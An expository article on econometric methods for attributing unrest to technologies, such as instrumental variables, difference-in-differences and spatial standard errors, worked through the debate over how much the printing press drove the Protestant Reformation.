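# Did the technology cause the upheaval? Econometric methods from the printing press to AI

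## What it means to attribute unrest to a technology

Attributing unrest to a technology means claiming that some of the riots, killings or political hostility that followed it would not have happened without it. Economists, political scientists and historians have made such claims about the printing press, threshing machines, radio, the mobile internet and social media, and have disputed most of them. Researchers have begun to ask the same question about artificial intelligence. Their methods come mostly from econometrics, the branch of statistics that economists developed for questions they can seldom test by experiment.

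It is difficult to attribute unrest to a technology because technologies tend to go to places that already differ from the rest in wealth, literacy and conflict. Printers set up shop where people could read and pay, broadcasters built transmitters within reach of listeners, and Facebook opened first on American college campuses. If towns with a press later saw more religious violence than towns without one, the press may have caused it, or a rich and quarrelsome merchant class may have both attracted the printers and produced the violence. The merchant class would then be a *confounder*, something that influences both who gets the technology and how much unrest there is.

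Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, places this worry at the origin of econometrics. Statisticians began with randomized experiments on plots of farmland, which have no influence over the fertilizer they get, whereas economists began with people, firms and governments that make choices, and those who choose a thing are often "different to begin with". For unrest, the most important difference is prior conflict, meaning hostility, grievance or division that existed in a place before the technology arrived. A simple comparison of towns with and without presses exaggerates the press's effect if divided towns seek presses to print their factions' pamphlets, and hides it if a nervous government keeps presses out of those towns.

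### The effect and the attributable share

The effect of a technology on a place is the unrest observed there minus the unrest the place would have had, over the same period, without the technology. The *attributable share* turns this into a fraction:

attributable share = (observed unrest − unrest without the technology) ÷ observed unrest

If a town had 30 riots in a year and would have had 10 without the technology, then the technology caused 20 of them, or two thirds of the total. Archives can record the 30 riots, but no one can observe the 10 that would have happened without the technology. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, stress that it applies to whole societies as much as to individuals, so there is no direct way to measure how a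 country would have fared without social media. Every method below estimates the missing number from other places or other times.

Epidemiologists have used the same fraction for decades to estimate, for example, how much of a disease is due to smoking. One version covers only the exposed. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) defines it as one minus the ratio of the risk the exposed would have faced without the exposure to the risk they did face. Another version covers the whole population. It subtracts the risk among the unexposed from the overall risk, then divides the result by the overall risk. If 20% of all towns riot and 15% of towns without a press riot, the share of riots attributed to the press is 5/20, or 25%. This calculation assumes that towns with a press would otherwise have rioted at the same rate as towns without one, so any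 confounder biases the result.

Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that this fraction, the share of cases attributed to an exposure, has no clear meaning until its user specifies how the exposure would be removed. Her example is deaths due to obesity. Reducing obesity through diet and exercise would prevent a different number of deaths than reducing it through liposuction, and neither number need match the published share. "Without radio" is ambiguous in the same way, because a government might jam one station or confiscate every receiver, and newspapers might or might not fill the gap. Levine also points out that defining the exposure more broadly tends to raise the share. If being over 15 counts as a risk factor for breast cancer, the share reaches 100%, which is uninformative. A claim that "mass communication" caused most of a revolution could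 be uninformative for the same reason.

Removing a technology can also have a different effect from never introducing it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare a platform's possible effect to that of a match on dry tinder, which becomes hard to detect once the fire is burning. Switching the platform off might then prevent very little unrest, even if its arrival had caused a great deal. For historical attribution, the relevant comparison is usually a world in which the technology never arrived or arrived later.

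### The average effect and the single upheaval

Knowing whether a technology raises unrest on average can still leave open how much of a particular upheaval it caused. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the distinction with a lawsuit. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show first that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court held that they had not established the first point for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams, though it was willing to consider it for 80. The two women whose cases served as tests also lost on the second point.

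Even a perfect experiment may not show whether a treatment caused a particular outcome. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) gives the example of a trial in which a medicine raises the proportion of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. If the medicine never harms anyone, half of the healthy treated children would have been healthy without it, so the probability that it made a given one of them healthy is 50%. But the trial would have produced the same figures if the medicine had made every naturally healthy child ill and cured all the others, in which case the probability is 100%. The figures are also consistent with any probability in between.

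The second story is far-fetched for a medicine but less so for a communication technology, which can carry calls to violence into one town and appeals for calm into another. If a radio station provoked riots in some towns and prevented them in others, its average effect could be close to zero even though it was the decisive cause of half the riots that took place.

Statisticians usually narrow the range by assuming that the exposure never prevents the outcome. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) traces this solution to work by Judea Pearl and Jin Tian around 2000. If there is also no confounding, the range narrows to a single figure, and the probability that the exposure caused a given case equals the attributable share among the exposed. Some courts have in effect adopted that reasoning. In litigation over silicone breast implants in 2004, a federal court in California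 required evidence that the implants at least doubled the risk of disease, which is the point at which the probability reaches 50%. For riots, I would need a specific argument before assuming that the exposure never prevents the outcome.

### Causes that need each other

People often put the question as a contest: was it the technology, or the conflict that was there before? The contest may have no answer, even for someone who knows every relevant fact. Suppose riots per year depend on the two causes like this:

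| | Without the technology | With the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Without prior conflict | 2 | 2 |
| With prior conflict | 10 | 30 |

Suppose a place with both the technology and a prior conflict has 30 riots. Removing the technology would leave 10 riots and prevent 20. Removing the prior conflict would leave 2 and prevent 28. These add up to 48 prevented riots, but 2 of the 30 would have happened with neither cause, so only 28 can be attributed to the two causes. The sum is 20 too high because 20 riots need both causes and are counted twice.

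There are several ways to make the contributions add up to 28. If the conflict is added first, it gets 8 and the technology gets 20. If the technology is added first, it gets nothing and the conflict gets all 28. Averaging the two orders gives the technology 10 and the conflict 18. One can also list their combined effect separately, which leaves 8 for the conflict, none for the technology and 20 for the combination. All four splits are arithmetically correct, and no further fact about the riots would favour one over another.

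The same problem occurs in medicine, with real figures. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* examines a 2017 estimate of the share of global oesophageal cancer deaths due to each of five risk factors, including smoking (39.1%) and alcohol (31.8%). The five shares add up to 115.8%, even without counting other causes. The paper's own method gives interactions a separate share, attributing 41.9% of the deaths to the five factors acting alone, about a third to their combinations, and the remaining quarter to other causes. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* belongs to the line of work that removes causes one after another, so each cause's share depends on the order of removal.

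Separate shares can add up to more than the joint share even when the causes don't work together. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which no worker has both exposures, yet the separate shares add up to 54% and the joint share is about 44%. The excess in that example comes from the formula, which assigns only the baseline risk to everyone without the first exposure, including those who have the second.

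Levine, following the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, concludes that it is meaningless to divide causality among factors that act together. That is right, but because the conflict was there first, we can still ask how much unrest the technology's arrival added. In the example, it added 20 riots. Most of the empirical studies estimate something like this. It doesn't follow that prior conflict was responsible only for the remaining riots.

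### Instruments

An *instrument* is a variable that shifts exposure to the technology and, by assumption, affects unrest in no other way. Distance is a common choice. Suppose a technology spreads outward from one city. Among places near the city, 60% adopt it and 30% have a riot; among places far away, 20% adopt it and 22% have a riot. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would reintroduce confounding, so the researcher compares all near places with all far ones, regardless of adoption. Near places are 40 percentage points more likely to adopt the technology and 8 points more likely to have a riot. The 40-point difference is the *first stage*, the measured effect of the instrument on exposure. If nearness affects rioting only by spreading the technology, the 40 extra adopters per hundred places must account for the 8 extra riots. The estimated effect of adoption is therefore 8/40, or a 20-percentage-point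 increase in the chance of a riot.

The division is simple, but the result is valid only if the assumptions hold. The first is that nearness is as good as random, so that near and far places would have been alike apart from the technology. Imbens describes a study of heart attack patients that used distance to a hospital with special facilities as the instrument for intensive treatment. People near such hospitals tend to live in cities, and city people differ in other ways, so the researchers also adjusted for distance to the nearest hospital of any kind. A study of presses or transmitters needs a similar adjustment, because places near a centre of innovation are usually also near a market and a garrison.

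Even a random instrument can violate the *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that it affects the outcome only through the technology. Imbens considers this the most critical assumption and typically the most controversial. In one of his examples, researchers sent randomly chosen doctors a letter encouraging them to vaccinate patients against flu. The letter might also have led doctors to tell patients to avoid crowds, and the estimate would then attribute the effect of that advice to the vaccine.

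Small violations can bias the estimate a lot, especially when the first stage is weak. Suppose roads out of the city carried agitators as well as machines, and this alone raised rioting by 2 points in the near places. The correct estimate would then be 6/40, or 15 points instead of 20. If nearness had raised adoption by only 10 points instead of 40, the same 2 points of rioting would have thrown the estimate off by 20 points.

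The method also assumes that the instrument pushes no place in the reverse direction, meaning that no place would adopt the technology if it were far away but refuse it if it were near. The data can contradict these assumptions in one way. When the outcome is yes or no, the assumptions imply that the gap in rioting cannot exceed the gap in adoption. A gap of 50 points in rioting and 40 in adoption would violate this limit. A gap of 8 points in rioting and 40 in adoption easily passes the check, but passing does little to show that the assumptions hold.

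The 20 points are a *local effect*, the effect on places whose exposure the instrument changed. In the example, 20% of places adopt even when they are far away, and 40% don't adopt even when they are near. Distance doesn't change adoption in either group, so it can't be used to estimate the effect there. The estimate applies to the remaining 40%, which adopt only if they are near, and no one can identify those places individually. The share may be much smaller, as with the letters to doctors, which changed the behaviour of about 12% of the patients. For those patients, the estimated effect of vaccination was 12.5 points fewer hospital visits for flu, with a standard error of 9. For all patients together, the same data and assumptions are consistent with anything from 24 points fewer to 64 points more.

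Some critics think this makes the local effect nearly useless. The economist Angus Deaton wrote that he found it hard to make any sense of it, and the epidemiologists Swanson and Hernán (2014), in *Think Globally, Act Globally*, object that it concerns an unknown subset of the population whose size many studies do not report. Imbens replies that an instrument is a second-best method from the start. If a trial enrolled only men, a researcher interested in everybody should report the result for men and admit the limitation rather than discard the trial.

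The reply is fair when the question is whether a technology can raise unrest, but it helps less with estimating the share of unrest attributable to the technology. Among a hundred near places, the instrument accounts for 8 of the 30 riots, or 27%. If the 20 eager places that would have adopted the technology anywhere responded just as strongly, it caused 12 of the 30, or 40%. They may have responded far more strongly, since places that go out of their way to get a press may want to use it in a dispute.

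A local effect also does not settle how the technology and the surrounding conflict worked together. The political scientist Scott Straus had argued that hate radio broadcasts in Rwanda mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a blog post on an early study of the broadcasts, notes that an estimate of a local effect cannot disprove him. All the villages in such a study lie inside the same violent country. In terms of the riot table, the researcher compares 30 with 10 and never observes the row with 2 and 2.

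### Difference-in-differences

Where no instrument is available, researchers can follow places over time. *Difference-in-differences* compares the change in places that got the technology with the change in places that did not. Suppose riots per year rise from 10 to 18 in the adopting places and from 8 to 11 in the others. The method adds the others' increase of 3 to the adopters' starting point of 10 to estimate that the adopters would have had 13 riots without the technology. The effect is therefore 5 riots per year, and the attributable share is 5/18, or 28%. Comparing the adopters before and after would give an effect of 8, and comparing the two groups only in the later period would give 7. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call difference-in-differences arguably the most popular research design for causal questions outside experiments.

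The central assumption of difference-in-differences is *parallel trends*: without the technology, both groups would have changed equally. Adopters may be richer, more literate or more violent than non-adopters, as long as the difference would have stayed constant. This improves on a plain comparison, but it does not help if the technology went where conflict was already growing faster. The assumption also depends on the unit of measurement. Riots in the non-adopting places rose by 3, or 37.5%. If riots among the adopters would also have risen by 37.5% without the technology, they would have reached 13.75, and the estimated effect would fall to 4.25. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, warn that it is often unclear which version of the assumption a researcher should believe.

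The usual check is whether the two groups moved in parallel before the technology arrived. This is useful, but people trust it too much. Groups that moved in parallel can later diverge for unrelated reasons. Roth and colleagues repeat other economists' example that boys and girls grow at about the same rate until 13 and then diverge, but bar mitzvahs don't make boys taller. The check can also miss an existing divergence. A steady difference in trends that is small enough for the test to miss half the time will also produce a false finding of an effect half the time, ten times the 5% rate that the customary threshold is meant to allow.

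Roth and colleagues prefer that researchers ask how large a violation of parallel trends it would take to overturn the result. Suppose the gap between the two groups had never changed by more than 2 riots from one period to the next before the technology arrived. Leaving sampling error aside, the gap would have had to change by two and a half times that much for other reasons, just when the technology arrived, to account for the whole estimated effect of 5 riots. Whether that is plausible depends on what else happened that year, which is a question for historians.

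Earlier trends are also ambiguous because people can react to a technology before it arrives, as workers do when they protest against a machine they have only heard about. If 2 of the adopters' 10 early riots were protests of that kind, the true effect is 7, but the method still gives an estimate of 5. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) shows that a divergence before the technology arrives may reflect such anticipation, non-parallel trends or both, so it need not discredit a study.

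Finally, the method assumes no *spillovers*, meaning effects of one place's exposure on places that were not exposed. Unrest can spread, so this assumption is often doubtful. If 1 of the 3 additional riots in the non-adopting places had spread from a neighbour with the technology, the effect on the adopters would be 6, and the calculation would also omit the riot that the technology caused in the non-adopting place. The bias can also go the other way, for instance if agitators leave quiet towns for places where people will listen to them. Relatedly, effects on individuals may not add up to the effect on a society.

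### Dates of arrival

Technologies rarely reach every place at once, and researchers can use the differences in timing as evidence. Suppose a broadcaster covers the north of a country in 1930 and the south in 1935. Until 1935, the south can serve as a comparison for the north. If riots jump in the north in 1930 and in the south in 1935, any rival explanation has to fit both dates, and a bad harvest or a national election seldom will. But two regions are too few. A strike that happened to break out in the north in 1930 would spoil the comparison, even if the researcher had data from many villages in each region. With dozens of regions and many dates, such coincidences tend to cancel out.

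The order in which places got radio must also be unrelated to where unrest was about to rise. That is plausible if an engineer's schedule or a shortage of equipment delayed radio in the south, but not if the government held it back because it feared trouble there. After 1935 every place has radio, so none can serve as a comparison without it. A careless analysis that keeps comparing the south with the north can even get the sign of the effect wrong.

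### Placebo tests

None of these assumptions can be proved directly, so researchers look for evidence that would appear if one were false. A *placebo test* repeats the analysis where no effect can exist, to see whether the method finds one anyway. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) describes an example from Ukraine. Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas had found that precincts with better reception of Russian television news voted more for pro-Russian parties in 2014. Those precincts might have been pro-Russian anyway. But precincts with better reception of Russian sports channels showed no such leaning, and among satellite dish owners, who did not depend on the terrestrial signal, the strength of the news signal was unrelated to support for Russia.

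Passing a placebo test is stronger evidence for a study when the study would probably have failed if its assumptions were false. Suppose a sound study fails the test 5% of the time. If an unsound one fails 80% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the study is sound by 0.95/0.20, or nearly five. If an unsound one fails only 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.06. Eggers and colleagues report that researchers tend to present a pass as validation even when the test had little chance of finding a problem. They also recommend placebo tests for detecting overstated precision, which is a separate problem from confounding. It is a particular danger in geographic data, because neighbouring places resemble each other and a chance pattern can look like strong evidence.

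## The printing press, the Reformation and witch trials

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz, on the Rhine, around 1450, and by 1500 sixty of Europe's hundred largest cities had a press. In October 1517 Martin Luther circulated ninety-five theses against abuses in the Catholic Church from Wittenberg, a small town in Saxony. By the end of the year his writings had appeared in print as far away as Basel. Over the following decades many cities left the Catholic Church in the Protestant Reformation, especially in the Holy Roman Empire, a collection of principalities and free cities that covered much of central Europe.

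Historians have argued for centuries about how much the press contributed to the Reformation. Luther called printing God's "highest and ultimate gift of grace". Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, in their history of the printed book, thought it "ridiculous" to call the Reformation a child of the press. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) was the first study to test the connection statistically.

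Rubin measures whether a city had become Protestant by 1530, 1560 and 1600, not how much violence occurred. Conversion and violence did not always go together. In Strasbourg and Ulm, the city councils brought in the Reformation themselves by inviting sympathetic preachers. Rubin mentions the Peasants' War, a wave of uprisings across most of Germany between 1524 and 1526, only in a footnote, where he adds that Luther rejected the peasants' grievances. Catholic rulers were responsible for some of the killing. The Spanish Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555. To estimate the press's effect on violence from its effect on confession, one would also need to know how much violence a city's conversion caused, both there and elsewhere.

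### Cities with and without a press

Rubin's sample covers 756 cities in western and central Europe, of which 178 had a press by 1500. At first sight, presses seem to have kept cities Catholic. By 1600, 29.8% of the cities with a press were Protestant, against 35.1% of those without one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, and the picture changes when one separates big cities from small ones:

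| Share Protestant by 1600 | With a press by 1500 | Without a press by 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| All cities | 29.8% of 178 | 35.1% of 578 |
| 10,000 inhabitants or more | 24.8% of 105 | 16.5% of 91 |
| Fewer than 10,000 | 37.0% of 73 | 38.6% of 487 |

Among big cities, those with a press were Protestant more often than those without, by 8 percentage points. Among small cities there was hardly any difference, and neither gap is statistically significant. The overall figure is negative because printers settled mostly in big cities, and most big cities stayed Catholic, including all those in Italy and Spain. Rubin also reports regressions without controls in which the press appears to lower a city's chance of being Protestant by much more, 20.5 percentage points for 1600. Those figures are best ignored because the regressions leave out the constant term, which amounts to assuming that half of the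 cities without a press were Protestant.

Besides city size, Rubin controlled for other things that could have influenced both printing and religion. These were whether a city had a university by 1450 or a bishop by 1517, whether it was a free city of the Empire or belonged to a lay lord, whether it was in the Hanseatic League of northern trading towns, whether it lay on water, how close it was to other large populations, and what region it was in. He also controlled for its distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement, because a city near Luther might have converted early whether or not it had a press.

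With all of this held constant, cities with a press were no more likely than others to be Protestant by 1530. They were 9.4 percentage points more likely by 1560 and 11.0 points more likely by 1600. Rubin found this timing odd, because if pamphlets spread the new ideas, the press should have mattered most at the beginning.

Rubin suspected that a confounder was hiding the early effect. The Church was one of the printers' best customers, ordering indulgences, prayer books and propaganda for its campaign against the Turks. Cities with many literate churchmen would therefore have attracted presses and resisted Luther. Pre-printing literacy can't be measured well enough to control for it, so Rubin used an instrumental variable.

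### Distance from Mainz

The instrument is a city's distance from Mainz. The first printers were Gutenberg's apprentices and business partners, and the metal alloys needed to cast type remained a secret within a small group. Printing therefore spread outward from Mainz, at least at first. In Rubin's data, doubling the distance from Mainz lowers a city's chance of having a press by about 12 or 13 percentage points, other things equal. The estimated effect of a press becomes much larger when he uses this instrument:

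| Effect of a press on the chance of being Protestant | With controls only | With distance from Mainz as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| By 1530 | 0.1 points | 52.1 points |
| By 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| By 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

The effect now declines over the century, as one would expect if presses started the movement but princes, the Catholic Counter-Reformation and the arrival of presses elsewhere mattered more later. The abstract of the published version, Rubin (2014), reports only the final estimate, that cities with a press were "at minimum 29 percentage points more likely" to be Protestant by 1600.

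The influence of the Church is only a partly convincing explanation for the jump from 0.1 to 52.1 points. Rubin had already controlled for bishops and universities, so any remaining Church influence would have had to be strong enough to hide an effect of fifty points.

Both figures could also be right, but for different cities. The instrument gives only a local effect, which leaves out large commercial centres like Cologne that would probably have had printers anyway. Smaller places near Mainz might have responded more strongly to a press, for instance because few other sources of new ideas reached them.

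Distance from Mainz may also have affected religion by some route other than the press. In the 1530 results, doubling the distance goes with a drop of 12.5 points in the share of cities with a press and roughly 6.5 points in the share that were Protestant. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the estimated effect of the press, 52 points. Suppose that 3 of the 6.5 points were due to something else that faded with distance from the Rhineland, such as trade or contact with reform-minded clergy. The effect of the press would then be 3.5/12.5, or 28 points, which is nearly half below the original estimate.

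Rubin checked for such flaws and found that, other things equal, distance from Mainz did not predict whether a city was free, had a bishop, lay on water or belonged to the Hanseatic League, nor how fast it grew in the fifteenth or sixteenth century. This offers some reassurance. But an earlier study by the economist Jeremiah Dittmar, using a different sample, found that cities nearer Mainz grew differently in the sixteenth century, and no one can run the same check on literacy, which was the reason for using an instrument.

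The result for 1600 is also less secure than the other two. A standard test gives no clear evidence that the instrument was needed for that year, so the simpler estimate of 11 points may be just as good. When Rubin used an alternative model that treats having a press as a yes-or-no variable, the estimate for 1600 turned negative, though not significantly. The evidence that presses helped start the Reformation is stronger than the evidence that they determined which places were Protestant in 1600.

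### Clock towns

A press needed customers and people who could operate and repair it. In *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021) used public mechanical clocks to identify towns with such people. Building and maintaining a tower clock took technical knowledge and fine metalwork, and many of these skills were also useful to a printer. Boerner and his colleagues estimate that towns with a clock were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500.

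Towns that got presses already differed from other towns before Gutenberg had printed anything. That would bias a comparison of towns if skilled craftsmen were also more receptive to Luther for reasons unrelated to printing, for example because they were literate and resented paying for the clergy's privileges. Rubin's 2012 controls do not include clocks, but according to *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, clock towns became Protestant more often largely because they were more likely to get a press.

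If this is right, the evidence from clocks gives some support to the claim that printing mattered. The result depends on a chain of estimated steps, from clocks to presses to Protestantism, and each step needs its own assumption about what else might have differed between the towns. The study is more useful as evidence about which towns got the technology. Those towns already differed from others in ways that controlling for wealth and population would have missed, including the presence of a class of craftsmen.

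### Distance from anywhere

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, questions the practice of using distance from a birthplace as an instrument. The main target is distance from Wittenberg, which the economists Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann introduced in 2009 to study whether Protestantism had made parts of Prussia more literate and prosperous. They reasoned that because travel was expensive, Luther's ideas must have spread outward from Wittenberg in circles.

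Zhao checked this against records of what printers published and when. Between 1517 and 1530, 63 European cities printed works by or about Luther, and those nearer Wittenberg did not start earlier. Rome had his theses by January 1518. In a large sample of pamphlets, nearly half of Luther's editions came from presses more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg, roughly the distance to Cologne or Augsburg. When presses within and beyond that distance printed the same pamphlet, they did so in the same year 83% of the time, and the more distant presses were about a month later on average. Most cities that turned Protestant took years to decide, so a month's delay can hardly explain which cities converted.

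Yet distance from Wittenberg does predict which cities became Protestant. To find out why, Zhao used a 2012 regression by the economist Davide Cantoni that relates a German city's religion in 1600 to its distance from Wittenberg and many other features. Zhao replaced Wittenberg with each of 25 other places in turn, including Rome, Vienna, Karl Marx's birthplace in Trier, the Lorelei rock on the Rhine and an arbitrary point in the Black Forest. For 24 of the 25, closer cities were more likely to be Protestant, and the relationship was statistically significant, in 21 cases at the 1% level. The apparent effect of closeness to Rome, the seat of the papacy, was more than three times that of closeness to Wittenberg.

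Zhao used a simulation to show how this can happen. It placed two points at random on a square map and made an outcome depend entirely on distance from one of them, the true centre. A regression then tested whether distance from the other, irrelevant point predicted the outcome. Zhao repeated this for 100 pairs of points, with 1,000 random samples of 1,000 locations for each pair. Distance from the irrelevant point was statistically significant at the 5% level 94.3% of the time. Even when the outcome had spread from 50 separate centres, distance from a single irrelevant point was significant at the 1% level in about 60% of trials.

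This happens because towns in different places differ in their distance from almost every point on the map. If Protestantism becomes rarer towards the south-west for any reason, distance from almost any point will be correlated with it to some degree.

Real data on a few hundred cities would produce fewer false alarms than Zhao's simulation, which let the researcher observe each place's exact chance of adoption. With no random noise, even a faint relationship would come out as significant. The exercise still shows that a significant result for Wittenberg is very weak evidence that Wittenberg was the source. Wittenberg may nonetheless have been important despite the 24 successful substitutes, because if the Reformation had spread from there, distances from Leipzig and Dresden would have predicted it too, for the same geometric reason.

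The choice of place can also reverse the estimated effect. In Becker and Woessmann's Prussian data, 13 of the 25 substitutes passed, or nearly passed, an older rule of thumb for how well a usable instrument must predict Protestantism. Protestantism appears to have raised literacy when Wittenberg is the instrument, but to have lowered it when Rome or Geneva is used instead.

Becker and Rubin have since worked with other colleagues on a different account, in which the Reformation spread through personal ties such as Luther's connections to other cities. This account doesn't assume that ideas spread outward in circles. But people choose their friends and correspondents, so it doesn't supply a new instrument, and Zhao declines to propose one for that reason.

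### What carries over to Mainz

Most of Zhao's tests concern Wittenberg, so the 24 out of 25 and the 94.3% should not be read as results about Rubin's study. The general point still applies to Rubin, because distance from Mainz and religion both varied smoothly across the map and could be correlated even if printing had no effect on religion. Zhao also objects that more than 120 cities across 12 of today's countries had presses by 1480. A town that wanted one in the 1490s could have found a printer much nearer than Mainz, which makes it doubtful that distance from Mainz still determined who had a press by 1500.

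In Rubin's defence, he had a better reason than the correlation to expect distance from Mainz to matter, at least in the first decades. A press required expensive equipment and a trained man who knew how to cast type, whereas a pedlar could carry Luther's ideas to a new town. Rubin also compared cities within regions and held constant their distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, which removes some of the smooth pattern, though perhaps not all of it. His first stage is not especially strong, however. Its F-statistic, which measures how clearly the instrument predicts who has a press, lies between 11 and 14.5. The old rule of thumb set the threshold at 10, but Zhao cites a recent proposal to require more than 100.

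I find the direction of Rubin's effect plausible, partly because the reformers used the press to print pamphlets of about eight pages, which people could hide and read aloud to those who couldn't read. I am less sure of the 52-point estimate, because it depends on an instrument, and the method would magnify any flaws in that instrument. The data can't rule such flaws out.

### Why 250 towns can be worth a dozen

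Distance instruments are subject to a wider problem called *spatial autocorrelation*, the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other. Twenty villages in one valley may share a dialect, a landlord and a bad harvest. If all twenty turn Protestant, the evidence is closer to one independent observation than to twenty. Ordinary statistical formulas treat the villages as twenty independent observations, which makes the evidence look more precise than it is.

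In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) measured how often unrelated variables appear related when nearby places resemble each other. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". They generated the two separately, so neither could influence the other, but made each vary smoothly, so neighbouring towns had similar values. Then they tested for a relationship between the two. Researchers usually call a result significant if the estimate is at least about twice its standard error, which should happen by chance only 5% of the time. It happened in 38% of the simulations. In 8%, the estimate was more than four times its standard error, which most readers would take as overwhelming evidence.

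The degree of resemblance they assumed between towns is typical of real historical data. It makes an average over the 250 towns about as uncertain as an average over 12 unrelated towns. To bring the false alarm rate back down to 5%, a researcher would have to ignore any estimate smaller than 4.4 times its standard error.

To correct for this, Conley and Kelly first fit a flexible surface over the map to capture broad patterns, such as a decline from north to south, and add it to the regression. The regression then uses only each town's departure from the pattern around it. Nearby towns may still resemble each other after that, so Conley and Kelly also divide the map into a few large regions, usually four, and base the margin of error on differences between the regions. With only four regions, an estimate has to be at least 3.2 times its standard error to be significant.

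They also check each analysis with a placebo test for spatial data. They replace the historical variable with random noise that varies just as smoothly across the map, run the analysis many times, and count how often the noise appears to have an effect. This happens about 5% of the time in a sound analysis, but the typical figure in the published studies they examined was 27%.

Those studies were 30 well-known papers from leading journals, each claiming that some feature of the past still shapes the same places today. Most had originally reported p-values (the chance of seeing a result at least as strong if there were no effect) of around 0.001 or less. After the remedy, 2 of the 30 were significant at the 5% level. None of the 30 is about the effects of printing, but they include Becker and Woessmann's study of Protestantism and literacy. Its estimated effect shrank by only about a sixth,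 but the margin of error grew much more, and the p-value rose to 0.12.

Losing statistical significance does not refute a result. In that example, the estimated link between Protestantism and literacy barely changed, but it could no longer be confidently distinguished from zero. Conley and Kelly stress that they have not disproved any of the studies, and say of the supposed legacies of history that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". Their method is also deliberately cautious, and a real effect of two or two and a half standard errors would usually fail it.

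Rubin's study allows for resemblance among cities only within the same small territory, a practice they warn against. His 200 cities for 1530 fall into 102 groups, about two cities each, and two neighbouring groups can resemble each other as much as two neighbouring cities. His margins of error are therefore probably too narrow. The 1530 estimate would still be significant if its standard error were twice as large, but a 5% increase in the standard error would make the 1600 estimate of 28.7 points statistically indistinguishable from zero.

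### Deaths of printers

Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New Media and Competition*, avoided the problem with maps by using the deaths of printers, which could affect one city but not its neighbour.

The idea depends on how the printing trade worked, which a preliminary draft by Dittmar and Seabold (2017), *New Media and Market Structure*, describes in detail. About 40% of cities with printing had a single firm, and firms in the other cities often colluded. A master printer's heirs could seldom replace his knowledge of languages, mechanical skill and personal contacts. When he died, his firm weakened and his agreements with other firms lapsed. In 1480 the two largest printers in Venice formed a syndicate, but within a year both had died and the syndicate had dissolved. New printers, some from the same city and some from elsewhere, entered the market after such deaths.

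More competition among printers could help a radical message spread. City councils mostly opposed reform at first and gave their official printing to one favoured firm, which risked losing that contract if it printed reformist works. Its competitors had less to lose and needed something to sell. Most printers were not choosy about what they published. All five of the main firms in Strasbourg, including one run by a committed Catholic, published Protestant works.

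Dittmar and Seabold counted the printing firms just before Luther's theses appeared, because afterwards demand for Protestant pamphlets could have attracted printers, making the number of firms partly a result of the Reformation. To measure what the firms published, they trained a program on the wording of book titles by 459 authors whose religion was known. The program identified an author's religion correctly 86% of the time and let them classify the many works by obscure writers as well.

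Dittmar and Seabold's early results, summarized in a post that Naked Capitalism republished in 2015, cover more than 190 cities and towns, of which 55 had printing before 1517. One additional printing firm on the eve of the Reformation was associated with about 20% more Protestant content, after accounting for what each city had printed before. This association may not be causal, because a lively, argumentative city might both support more printers and buy more of Luther's work. Dittmar and Seabold therefore also use the timing of printers' deaths. If a printer happened to die in 1515 in one city and in 1525 in another, the first city would have had more competition when Luther's ideas arrived, for a reason unrelated to its taste for them. They report that this test confirms the finding, as the competition that followed deaths just before the Reformation increased religious printing, and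 Protestant printing most of all.

They also used deaths to study how much a city printed on any subject. An additional firm was associated with 2.9 more publications a year within the same city and decade. Using deaths in the previous two years as the instrument raises the estimate to 6.9, and using deaths in the previous ten years gives 3.6. All three estimates are positive, but the size of the instrumented estimate depends a good deal on the window.

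To study whether printing affected politics, Dittmar and Seabold looked at reform laws, by which city councils changed church services, set up public schools and expanded other public services. They compared 191 German-speaking cities by how many Protestant works each had printed between 1518 and 1521. A city one standard deviation higher in Protestant output was roughly 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to pass such a law by 1554. The difference was similar when they compared cities only with others in the same map square, about 70 kilometres across. They describe these figures as "suggestive correlations, not causal statements". But from a separate analysis based on printers' deaths, they conclude that Protestant printing did make reform laws more likely.

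They point out that before 1517, cities that later passed reform laws printed much the same religious material as other cities, and that a gap opened only in the 1520s. This resembles the usual check for parallel trends, but it could hardly have failed, because there was almost no Protestant writing to print before Luther.

Printers' deaths are a better instrument than distance in that they do not vary smoothly across a map, so Zhao's objection has little force against them. But the comparison is fair only between cities that started with similar numbers of printers, because a city with ten printers will lose a printer more often than a city with two. An epidemic could also kill a printer and unsettle his neighbours' faith in the same month. To check for this, Dittmar and Seabold collected data on the deaths of printers who had already retired, which should not affect competition but would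 reflect an unhealthy year.

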